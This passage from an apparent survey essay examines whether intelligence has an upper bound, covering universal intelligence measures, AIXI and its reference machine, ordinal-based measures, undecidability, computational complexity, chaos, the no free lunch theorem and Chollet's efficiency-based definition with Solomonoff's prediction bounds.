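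Whether the scores have an upper limit therefore depends partly on the scale. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so it can't produce a player better than the perfect one. It is more useful to ask whether there is a best agent, whether a machine could be that agent, and how much the last improvements would be worth. Hutter knows of no good argument that people are anywhere near the top, but can't rule it out.

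### The choice of reference machine

Program length depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal machine that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In the toy example, a different machine might need 3 bits for Constant and 2 for Alternate. The alternator would then outscore the stayer, 0.313 to 0.296.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change like this, but expected rankings of highly intelligent agents to be similar across simple machines. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter then showed that the problem also affects AIXI.

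For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run. A program that translates one machine's language into the other's has a fixed length, so program lengths differ by at most a constant, and a predictor with an unlucky machine makes only a limited number of extra errors. The predictor can correct itself because it sees the right answer every time, whereas an agent that acts sees only the results of what it did.

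Leike and Hutter exploit this gap. Their construction works for any routine that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. In that case, the environment behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once it does anything else. They call this zero-reward state "hell". They choose a universal machine on which this environment has such a short program that AIXI starts out 99% sure of being in it. While AIXI does nothing, this environment looks identical to the normal ones, so its confidence never falls. Any other action has about a 1% chance of being safe and can bring a reward of at most 1, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep doing nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if acting would in fact have brought the maximum reward.

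They call this a *dogmatic prior*, and it can make AIXI worse than chance. If the routine predicts only a third of a sequence of binary digits correctly, AIXI will still follow it, although tossing a coin would get half right. Measured on an ordinary machine, AIXI with such a prior can get almost the lowest possible score. Any routine a computer can follow, even doing nothing, gets almost the maximum score on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Each machine still has a top score, but no agent gets the top score on every machine.

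Nobody has managed to define "natural" in a way that would exclude these machines as contrived. Requiring a machine to imitate a standard one with a short translation program would not exclude the dogmatic machine in the example, which needs at most 7 bits to do so. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program is not much longer than a description of the routine, which is very short if the routine is to do nothing. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable solution.

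Another reply is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one explanation of its world at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploring fixes the dogmatism, but Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can even meet the standard BayesExp meets by falling into a trap, because it then only has to do as well as any agent in that trap can.

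### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Shane Legg and Joel Veness, 2011) turned the formula into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which provides some experimental evidence about the reference machine.

Legg and Veness avoided calculating K by sampling programs at random. If a universal machine reads random bits as its program, any particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 tries, which is about the weight the formula would give it. A plain average over many random programs therefore approximates the weighted sum. They tested several learning agents on a simple machine, and the agents they expected to be more intelligent got higher scores.

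This was the first machine they had tried, which suggests that sensible machines aren't rare. But it was also the only one, and the agents were so simple that their order was fairly obvious beforehand. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether two reasonable machines would rank two very capable systems in the same order.

Using a sample of programs also creates a test ceiling. Most of the sampled programs will be short, and the test can't distinguish between two agents that do equally well on every program in the sample.

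### Bennett's alternative bound

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, attributes the trouble with AIXI to treating intelligence as a property of software. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, so a claim about how well the program performs is always partly a claim about the interpreter. Bennett compares treating software apart from hardware to Descartes's separation of mind and body.

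Bennett proposes describing a system only by its inputs and outputs, and replacing simplicity with *weakness*, the number of possibilities a rule leaves open. Suppose a cook has served a guest a few dishes and found that the rice dishes were fine and the ones with peanuts were not. The rules "nothing with peanuts" and "only rice dishes" both fit these results and are about equally long. But the first might allow 900 of the cook's 1,000 recipes and the second only 40. Bennett would choose the first, on the principle that explanations should be "no more specific than necessary".

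If all tasks are equally likely, the weakest rule that fits the examples is the most likely to work on a wider task. This gives an upper bound on intelligence, which Bennett defines as the ability to generalise from few examples. The best possible system uses the weakest correct rule, and its body and hardware can make every distinction that would allow a still weaker rule. According to Bennett, this bound can't be reached either, because any physical system can make only finitely many distinctions, and too many would make its tasks intractable.

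The bound does not require choosing a reference machine, but it depends on counting all tasks equally. Bennett defends this by arguing that nothing in the environment makes one goal preferable to another. That may be so, but the tasks a living creature or a machine meets are not a random sample of all possible tasks, and a system could do better by favouring the kinds that come up often. The proposition also gives no numerical value for the bound, so it can't be used to measure how far below it people or present machines are.

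### Measures with no top

The universal intelligence measure gives very little credit for solving hard problems, which is not how we judge people. Hibbard points out in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* that all the environments above a certain complexity, usually the difficult ones, together count for almost nothing. Hibbard also objects that the formula counts rewards from the first move and so allows no time to learn.

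Hibbard's alternative measures intelligence with a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor wins if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. A predictor beats an evader if it wins every round after some point. Hibbard groups the evaders into levels, with more computing time at each higher level, and a predictor's intelligence is the highest level at which it can beat every evader.

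In a simpler version, the levels depend on how many internal states the evader has. An evader with one state has no memory and can do only four things: always play 0, always play 1, copy the predictor's last digit or play the opposite of it. A predictor can beat all four with at most three mistakes by listing them, predicting as if it faces the first one left on the list, and crossing that one out when a prediction fails. The same method works on every level, but the lists grow very fast, from 256 possible instruction tables for two states to about 10²⁶ for ten.

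No predictor can beat every evader. An evader that runs a copy of the predictor's program and plays the opposite of the predicted digit wins every round. The evader needs somewhat more resources than the predictor, which puts it on a higher level, but a bigger predictor can then beat it. The levels therefore have no maximum, although each predictor with limited resources has a finite score.

This measure has no maximum, but it partly measures computing power. The method for ten states uses the same idea as the method for one state, with a list 10²⁵ times longer. Hibbard accepts that resources are an important part of the score, and notes that, according to current physics, the universe contains a finite amount of information, so resources limit how high a real machine can score.

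*Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (Alexander and Hibbard, 2021) keeps the game but changes how the levels are numbered. It ranks evaders by how fast their computing time grows as the game goes on. Suppose the growth rates *n*, *n*², *n*³ and so on score 1, 2, 3 and so on. The function 2ⁿ eventually outgrows all of them, so it would need a score higher than every whole number, and no real number is that high. Alexander and Hibbard prove that the same problem arises with any real-number scale that has no upper limit and always gives faster-growing functions higher scores.

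They use *ordinals* instead, which continue the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, … past all the whole numbers. The first ordinal after the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, after infinitely many more steps, ω·2. On one of their scales, the growth rate *n* has the score ω, 2*n* has ω·2, *n*² has ω² and *n*ⁿ has ω^ω. The scale is hard to use in practice. They show that no procedure can always tell which of two predictors ranks higher on Hibbard's original measure, and say that their variations have the same problem.

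In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) had earlier proposed a measure that doesn't use a game. He imagines an agent alone in an empty room with nothing to do but prove theorems, and measures its intelligence by the ordinals it can name. The names are computer programs. A program that stops without printing anything names 0. A program that prints names of other ordinals names the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. So Print('End') names 1, Print('Print('End')') names 2, and the sequence continues forever.

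Continuing this way forever gives only whole numbers. Reaching ω requires noticing the pattern and writing a short loop that prints all of these programs. Repeating this leads to ω·2, ω·3 and so on, until someone notices the new pattern and writes a program for ω². Each jump requires finding a rule in particular cases and using it to go beyond them, so this is the closest of the formal measures to abstract reasoning. Alexander conjectures that each jump needs strictly more intelligence than the ones before, but offers no proof.

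There is no best agent on this scale either. For any agent whose knowledge a computer can list, there is a program that prints every name the agent knows, and that program is itself a name for an ordinal larger than all the ones the agent can name. The scores still have a limit, the first ordinal that no program can name, but no such agent can reach it.

Alexander also has a more intuitive argument against measuring intelligence with ordinary numbers. A master agent might spend eternity designing better and better sub-agents, all less intelligent than itself. If each improvement adds at least one point, the sub-agents must eventually exceed the master's finite score. The argument fails on a scale where the improvements can shrink, because scores such as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 can rise forever and stay below 1. In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) goes further and argues that reinforcement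 learning probably won't lead to general intelligence, because its rewards are ordinary numbers. This seems too strong, since a mathematician whose salary is an ordinary number can still reason about ordinals.

Alexander also uses the ordinal measure to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose one agent knows the program that generates everything a second agent knows, and also knows that the second agent is never wrong. Alexander proves that the first agent then has the higher score. An agent therefore can't build a more intelligent successor and know both of these things about it. Nor can there be an infinite chain of agents in which each one has this knowledge of the next, because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends. The proof doesn't rule out an agent building a more intelligent successor without knowing that it is always right, and human developers already release systems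 that they know make mistakes.

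## Questions that no reasoner can answer, or answer in time

Some questions have definite answers that no single method can always find, however long it runs. Other answers would take too long to calculate, or depend on measurements more precise than anyone can make. These limits all apply to reasoning as well as arithmetic, but some leave much more room than others for one reasoner to outdo another.

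### The halting problem

A program that counts to a million finishes, and one that keeps adding 1 runs forever. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. One example is a program that checks every even number from 4 upwards and stops at the first that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Anyone with a reliable test for whether programs stop could settle the conjecture by testing these few lines of code.

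It follows from work Alan Turing published in the 1930s that no test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a program called Tester always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which runs Tester on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Tester predicts. Contrary loops forever if Tester's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer is wrong, so Tester can't be right about every program.

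The proof rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't produce a program that nobody can understand. Anyone who has seen Tester's answer knows what Contrary will do, and existing software can prove that certain Windows device drivers always finish. A computer with a finite memory must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle a bigger machine could find out which by tracking its states. In practice this could take far too long, because even a million bits of memory have 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 301,000 digits.

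The physicist Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine could escape this limit, however intelligent it was. As far as anyone knows, everything in the universe follows quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. If so, no brain or machine can compute anything that a Turing machine can't, and greater intelligence can only make the computation more efficient. The argument depends on current physics, so it is not a proof.

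Other researchers had used similar reasoning to argue that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary machine is safely contained. Fox finds that the theorem behind such arguments doesn't automatically apply to traits like being contained, moral or intelligent, so a general test for intelligence may be possible in principle.

### What formal systems can't prove

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated precisely enough for a machine to check every step. Suppose such a system never proved anything false and could prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then go through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled whether a given program stops. That would be a working Tester, which is impossible, so no such system exists.

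Kurt Gödel had reached a similar conclusion by a different method in 1931. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives a slightly improved form of his first theorem: any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. His second theorem is that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

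According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement that one formal system can't prove is always provable in another, if only one that adds the statement as an axiom, so the first theorem doesn't show that some truths are unprovable in every system, as people often assume. Each system extended this way still has an unprovable statement of its own. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete system, as does Euclidean geometry, so a machine with enough time could settle every question that can be stated in their formal languages.

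Gödel's theorems therefore leave a mathematician or a machine free to keep adding axioms, but it is hard to know which ones to trust. Although Gödel's method constructs the unprovable statement mechanically, believing that statement depends on believing that the original system is consistent, which the system itself can't prove.

In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a related limit on proving that a rule is the simplest one. For every formal theory of arithmetic there is a number *c* such that the theory can't prove that any particular object needs a program longer than *c* bits. If a theory could prove that some object needs a program longer than, for example, a million bits, a short program could search the theory's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the object. The search program needs only the theory's rules and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits.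 This contradicts the proof that the object needs a program of more than a million bits.

This affects anyone looking for the simplest explanation of some data. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the record of a trillion coin tosses can reproduce it, but nobody can prove this about a particular record. A reasoner can prove that a simpler rule exists by showing it, but proving that no simpler rule exists soon becomes impossible. A reasoner may therefore find the simplest rule without being able to prove that it is the simplest.

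Chaitin's number *c* would make a poor scale for comparing reasoners. Raatikainen's *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* gives counterexamples to the usual view that *c* reflects a theory's strength.

### Powerful predictors have to be complicated

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

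Every predictor fails completely on some sequence, because a program like Hibbard's evader can always produce the opposite of the predicted digit. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then always repeats the last digit gets every digit wrong in the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Predicting at random doesn't help much, because the program can always produce the digit that the predictor is less likely to choose.

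Legg also argues that a predictor's length limits what it can learn. The program that generates the opposing sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions, so a short predictor must fail on some sequence that a short program can generate. To learn every sequence generated by a program of up to *n* bits, a predictor must be at least about *n* bits long.

Predictors only slightly longer than that exist. The one in Legg's proof contains a single large number, the count of programs up to *n* bits long that produce digits forever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until the counted number of them have produced enough digits, then copies one that matches the data so far. No general method can calculate this count for every *n*, because such a method would solve a version of the halting problem.

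Mathematicians also cannot always recognise such a predictor. Legg proves that once *n* is large enough, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns all these sequences. The argument resembles Chaitin's. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor, which is too complex for a short program to print. For reasonable formal systems, this limit appears when *n* is in the order of 1,000. Legg concludes that at some point, work on very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

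These results matter less in practice than they seem to, because the troublesome sequences take extremely long to compute. Legg also describes a simple predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. After seeing 100 digits, it runs every program up to 100 bits long for 2¹⁰¹ steps each. That is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop nearly 400 years. A short predictor could therefore, in principle, learn any sequence that people are likely to meet, but it would be far too slow to use.

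### Tasks with no fastest program

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program, unlike sorting by comparisons, which has a definite minimum number of steps. *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* (Weisstein) describes a yes-or-no task for which any program that takes T steps can be replaced by one that takes about log T. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, two replacements would cut a run of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to 1,000 and then to about 10. Another improvement is always possible, though each new program may be faster only on inputs above a certain size.

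Blum's task is highly artificial. Van Emde Boas explains in *Ten Years of Speedup* (1975) that its answers depend on a long list of other programs, each of which affects at most one answer. The programs near the top of the list take the most computation to check. For large enough inputs, these programs no longer affect the answers, so a faster program can store the early answers in a table and skip those checks. Storing more answers lets it skip more checks.

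Nobody can tell in general how long the table has to be, because some programs on the list never have an effect. Blum also proved that no general method can turn each program for such a task into a faster one. A new program might be faster only for inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make it useless in practice.

Gödel's, Legg's and Blum's theorems describe an endless series of improvements more than an upper limit. There is always a stronger formal system, a predictor that learns more sequences or a faster program for Blum's task. But no single procedure achieves every improvement, and for Blum's task there is no general way to find the next faster program.

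### Costs that grow exponentially

A problem that a computer can solve may still take too long. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits *n* towns and returns to the first. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes. A faster method than checking them all, from the 1960s, builds up the best routes through small groups of towns, but it still needs about *n*²2ⁿ steps.

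| Towns | Possible routes | Steps with the cleverer method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 30 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 10¹² |
| 60 | 7 × 10⁷⁹ | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ | 10³⁴ |

The better method takes far fewer steps, but the number still roughly doubles with each extra town, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns in the same time. Even Lloyd's laptop, running for a year, could handle no more than 178 towns.

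Some writers conclude that greater intelligence would achieve little. Ramez Naam, for instance, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. The essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the first AI could copy itself with little effort, giving a successor 100% as intelligent. He adds that Naam's model holds computing resources fixed, although an AI could acquire more of them.

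Gwern objects more broadly that statements about complexity usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases. Programs have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities, nearly 500 times the number that Lloyd's laptop could manage in the calculation above, by exploiting the structure of the particular map instead of working through every group of cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, a program had by 2007 found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

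It may also be possible to change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. The owner can paint lines or put barcodes on the floor so that the robot no longer needs to navigate well.

Statements about how fast computing time grows also leave out constant factors. If the time needed to plan a route doubles with each added town, a reasoner that runs a thousand times faster can handle about ten more towns in the same time, which could matter a great deal to a delivery firm. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, 2882, with a leading 2016 program's rating, 3358. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If no games are drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

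A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, objects that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to average cases. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) argues that shortcuts have fundamental limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate answers will be unable to solve some problems. An almost shortest delivery route is still useful, but approximation doesn't help with some tasks, such as opening a safe, which stays locked if one digit of the combination is wrong.

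These objections show that some problems will stay hard for everyone, but they don't support Naam's stronger conclusion. That conclusion would hold only if most valuable problems were of this kind and small improvements on them were worth little.

### Pinball and the weather

More thinking can't replace missing information. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing between three round discs on a flat, frictionless table. Simple geometry determines the ball's path, yet nobody could predict it for long.

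Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between discs is 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a tiny distance *d*.

- The ball hits the curved disc at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/R.
- The bounce doubles this, so the ball's direction is off by at least 2*d*/R.
- By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error is at least 2L*d*/R, or 5*d*.

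The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball could miss a disc it was predicted to hit in the centre.

Heninger treats an atom's width as the smallest possible error, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle would allow much smaller errors, around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, but this would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces. An observer who can measure to a tenth of a millimetre can predict the ball's path for about four bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine more.

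Weather has the same sensitivity to small errors. Heninger and Johnson (2023) report in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days the simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. They call this a "low ceiling", because even a superintelligence couldn't be very good at the task. Tic-tac-toe also leaves little room above human ability, but that is because people already play it almost perfectly.

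An unpredictable system can still have predictable averages. For example, we can forecast that Madrid will be warmer in July than in January, even though nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson note that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, though a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

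People can often avoid the chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that returns it to them, so they rarely have to predict a long series of bounces. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to this argument, gives the example of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which can swing chaotically but stays upright when vibrated rapidly. The reply also points out that people get a lot done even though chaos limits their plans too. How much a better reasoner could gain depends on how many regularities remain for it to find, which the pinball calculation can't determine.

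### No free lunch

In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist. He relied on the *no free lunch* theorem, by which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. He held that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is specialised for being an octopus.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. There are 16 sequences of four binary digits. Suppose a predictor sees the first three digits and has to guess the fourth. Each beginning, such as 0 0 0, belongs to two sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Whatever the predictor guesses, it is right about one and wrong about the other. Every method therefore gets exactly 8 of the 16 right, even one that ignores the first three digits.

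Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics but not the conclusion in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The theorem gives all sequences equal weight. Someone who believed they were equally likely would see a coin land heads a thousand times and still give even odds on the next toss. The world has patterns, so methods that look for them do better than methods that don't.

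Yudkowsky compares predictors that differ in how many patterns they can learn. One always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. A more general one uses a rule associated with the mathematician Laplace. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about 67%. The rule can learn any fixed bias, and if the coin is fair, it soon settles near 50% and predicts almost as well as a rule that assumes a fair coin. But if the tosses go heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails and so on, it only learns to give heads a chance of about a third, while a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss almost with certainty. *Solomonoff induction* is a more general, ideal method that considers every pattern a program can produce and favours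 shorter programs. Like AIXI, it cannot be run on a computer.

The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that there is no universal prior or learning method. The problem goes back to Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's logic of induction. Any predictor that a computer can run will fail to learn some computable patterns.

Chollet is therefore right that every reasoner depends on assumptions that suit some worlds better than others, but it doesn't follow that all reasoners are equally specialised. People, unlike octopuses, can work on the Moon, because the laws they learned on Earth still hold there. Chollet also argued that any mind needs experience of its particular environment. Yudkowsky agrees, but notes that this doesn't show whether a mind needs three days of experience or three decades.

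### Which limits apply to everyone equally

If Fox is right about physics, the halting problem limits every reasoner in the same way, because no person or machine can have a method that determines for every program whether it halts. Under the no free lunch theorem, every predictor gets the same score when averaged over all possible sequences. Neither result shows how two reasoners compare on the problems they actually meet, where one can still be better than the other.

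Chaos and exponential growth in computing time also limit every reasoner, but some reach these limits later than others. Better instruments make it possible to predict a few more bounces of the pinball, and a better method can find the shortest route through 85,900 cities instead of 178. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, makes a similar point about P ≠ NP, which, if true, would rule out fast exact methods for this travelling salesman problem and many others. He argues that it would limit all ordinary digital computers and plausibly brains too, but that machines could still surpass people by using better imperfect shortcuts.

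Walsh is right that no improvement in performance makes an undecidable problem decidable. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence wouldn't need to solve such problems, because there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty.

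## Intelligence as skill gained per unit of experience

A lookup table can score close to the maximum on Legg and Hutter's measure without having learned anything. Such a table scores almost nothing on Chollet's measure, which rates a system by how efficiently it turns existing knowledge and new experience into skill over a chosen set of tasks.

### The parts of the definition

Chollet separates a learning system from the program it produces. In training, a task presents situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. The system then writes a *skill program*, which has to handle new situations alone. Skill is the average score this program would get over all possible evaluations.

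The set of tasks is the *scope*. Each task has a value, ω, and a level of skill, θ, that counts as solving it. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest.

The other parts use program length. Chollet writes H(s|t) for the length of the shortest program that produces s from t. S is the shortest program that solves the task, I is the system before training, and T is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

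*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of S that T and I don't supply:

GD = H(S|T, I)/H(S).

Chollet describes this as the share "explained" by them, but his formula gives the share left over. One of his examples uses labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The short rule "true if above 0" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one. Handling new cases can require a longer program, so the shortest rule that fits past cases may predict new ones poorly.

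*Priors* are the share of S that the system has before training:

P = (H(S) − H(S|I))/H(S).

Only relevant knowledge counts. A robot that also knows French loses almost nothing on a parking task.

*Experience* is the new, relevant information in each training example, added up and divided by the length of S:

E = Σ [H(S|Iₜ) − H(S|Iₜ, dₜ)]/H(S),

where Iₜ is the system just before example *t* and dₜ is the data in that example. Noise adds nothing, and neither does anything the system has already absorbed. But if the system sees something useful and fails to absorb it, the same information counts again next time.

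The whole formula is

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p × GD/(P + E)].

The sum runs over every course of training that gets the system to θ, and p is the probability of each course. A system that succeeds half the time therefore gets less credit than one that always succeeds.

### Three ways to reach the same skill

Suppose three systems learn to sort parcels at a depot, and the shortest program that does the job is 100 bits long (a real one would be far longer). Each training example is a parcel with its correct destination, and contains 8 bits of information that a beginner needs.

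The fast learner starts with 20 of the 100 bits and absorbs everything it sees, so it needs ten parcels. The slow learner also starts with 20 bits, but it absorbs each parcel only the second time it sees it. It needs 20 showings, and the formula counts all 160 bits they offer. The developer of the third system built in 92 bits, so it needs only one parcel. Suppose GD is 0.4 for the two learners. For the third system, GD can't exceed 0.08, because only 8 bits are missing. With ω and θ both set to 1, the scores are as follows.

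| System | Showings | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow learner | 20 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Mostly built in | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | at most 0.08 | at most 0.08 |

All three systems end up equally good at sorting parcels. The third needs the least training but gets the lowest score, because its developer had already worked out most of the solution.

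The formula leaves out computing time and energy. If the fast learner took a century to think about each parcel, it would still score 0.40. Chollet suggests that other versions could include them, but considers efficient use of information the more useful target for AI research.

### What nobody can calculate

H is incomputable, like K in the universal intelligence formula, so no general method can calculate GD, P or E, or identify S or T.

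Estimates help only partly. The length of any program that solves the task is an upper limit on H(S). But P depends on the difference between two lengths, and if both estimates are too high, their difference may be too high or too low. Skill is easier to estimate, by running many evaluations. Somebody has to choose the scope, the values and the thresholds.

Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests such as his own ARC puzzles, not as the one true definition of intelligence. The puzzles give every solver the same few examples and assume only basic knowledge that people share.

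### Why the ratio has an optimum

The fast learner needed 100 bits and started with 20, so it had to get the other 80 from the parcels. It used the least information that any learner with the same start could have managed with.

This holds more generally. If a system finishes training with S itself, and didn't get there by a lucky guess, its priors and experience must together cover all of S. Ignoring small constants, P + E is then at least 1. GD can't exceed 1 − P, because the training can only reduce what the system lacked at the start. The score on each task, before weighting by value and skill, is therefore at most 1 − P. (A system might also solve the task with a program other than S. This argument gives no cap for that case.)

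Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 how little data an ideal predictor needs. Solomonoff induction weights programs by length, as the universal intelligence formula weights environments, and drops those that don't fit the data. Suppose a 100-bit rule generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The rule starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all the programs together start with at most 1. Whenever the predictor predicts the wrong digit, at least half the remaining weight belongs to programs that failed to predict the right one, and it drops them. After 100 mistakes, at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is left, and all of it belongs to the correct rule. The predictor therefore makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence.

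Solomonoff's theorem also covers rules that involve chance, such as a biased coin. Let pₜ be the true probability that digit *t* is a 1, and qₜ the predictor's estimate. Then

expected total of (qₜ − pₜ)² ≤ K × (ln 2)/2,

where K is the length of the rule in bits. For a 100-bit rule the limit is 34.7, or about 35. The proof has two steps:

- The predictor gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true rule gives it. The logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one is therefore never more than K ln 2.
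- Each digit's expected contribution to that logarithm is at least twice its squared error, so the squared errors add up to at most half of K ln 2.

An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the ideal predictor will be at least that far off no more than about 3,470 times on average, even in an endless sequence.

No other predictor could do much better on all such rules. Some rules list about 100 arbitrary digits and then print zeros forever. Nobody can predict arbitrary digits, and the safest estimate for each one, 50%, has a squared error of 1/4, which adds up to about 25. The lowest total error that any predictor could guarantee for 100-bit rules is therefore between about 25 and 35. Learning from data therefore has an optimum, at least for prediction, although reaching it would take unlimited computing.

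### Making a ball rounder

Chollet compared intelligence to an increasingly round ball in a March 2026 post, a comparison Towell disputes. Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, also quotes a second post, in which Chollet writes that smart people "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet on an individual level". Chollet expects machines to have other advantages, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but thinks people can get most of these from tools.

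Chollet therefore seems to place smart people near the optimum but not at it. Neither post gives evidence of how near they are. Towell offers some on Chollet's behalf, taking Solomonoff induction as the optimum and noting that people score about 85% on ARC, well above the AI systems of the time. That comparison is now out of date, and even at the time it showed only that people were ahead of those systems, not that they were near the optimum. Chollet also built ARC around knowledge that people have from early childhood, so we would expect them to score well.

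Solomonoff's theorem bounds an ideal learner's errors but not people's, so we can't use it to work out how close people come to the ideal. There is almost nothing left to gain if people need three examples where an ideal learner needs two, but a great deal if they need 3,000.

Smith had suggested a year earlier that people might be close to the theoretical maximum in a few narrow areas, such as finding patterns in sparse data. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman when talking about mathematics but like a fairly smart ordinary person when talking about where to get lunch. This contrast may show only that choosing lunch is too simple to reveal exceptional ability. It isn't evidence about how efficiently people learn in general.

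### Other dimensions and working memory

Towell grants that people are close to the optimum in sample efficiency, which is more than the evidence supports, but objects that this is only one dimension of intelligence. Others include speed, breadth and the number of things a mind can relate at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, don't justify conclusions about other kinds. These arguments are compatible with a bound on efficiency, but they mean that a system at the bound could still be surpassed in other ways that matter. Chollet concedes this in his list of machine advantages.

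The disagreement is sharper over working memory. Towell uses the usual estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. A notebook can store 500 more, but the person using it still has to compare them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them.

One such pattern is a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of ten switches are up. Someone who watches only seven of the switches will find no connection with the lamp if the other three are set at random, because the lamp is then on half the time whatever the seven are doing. Anyone who suspects the rule can check it on paper by counting the raised switches one by one, but the limit on working memory makes it hard to think of the rule in the first place.

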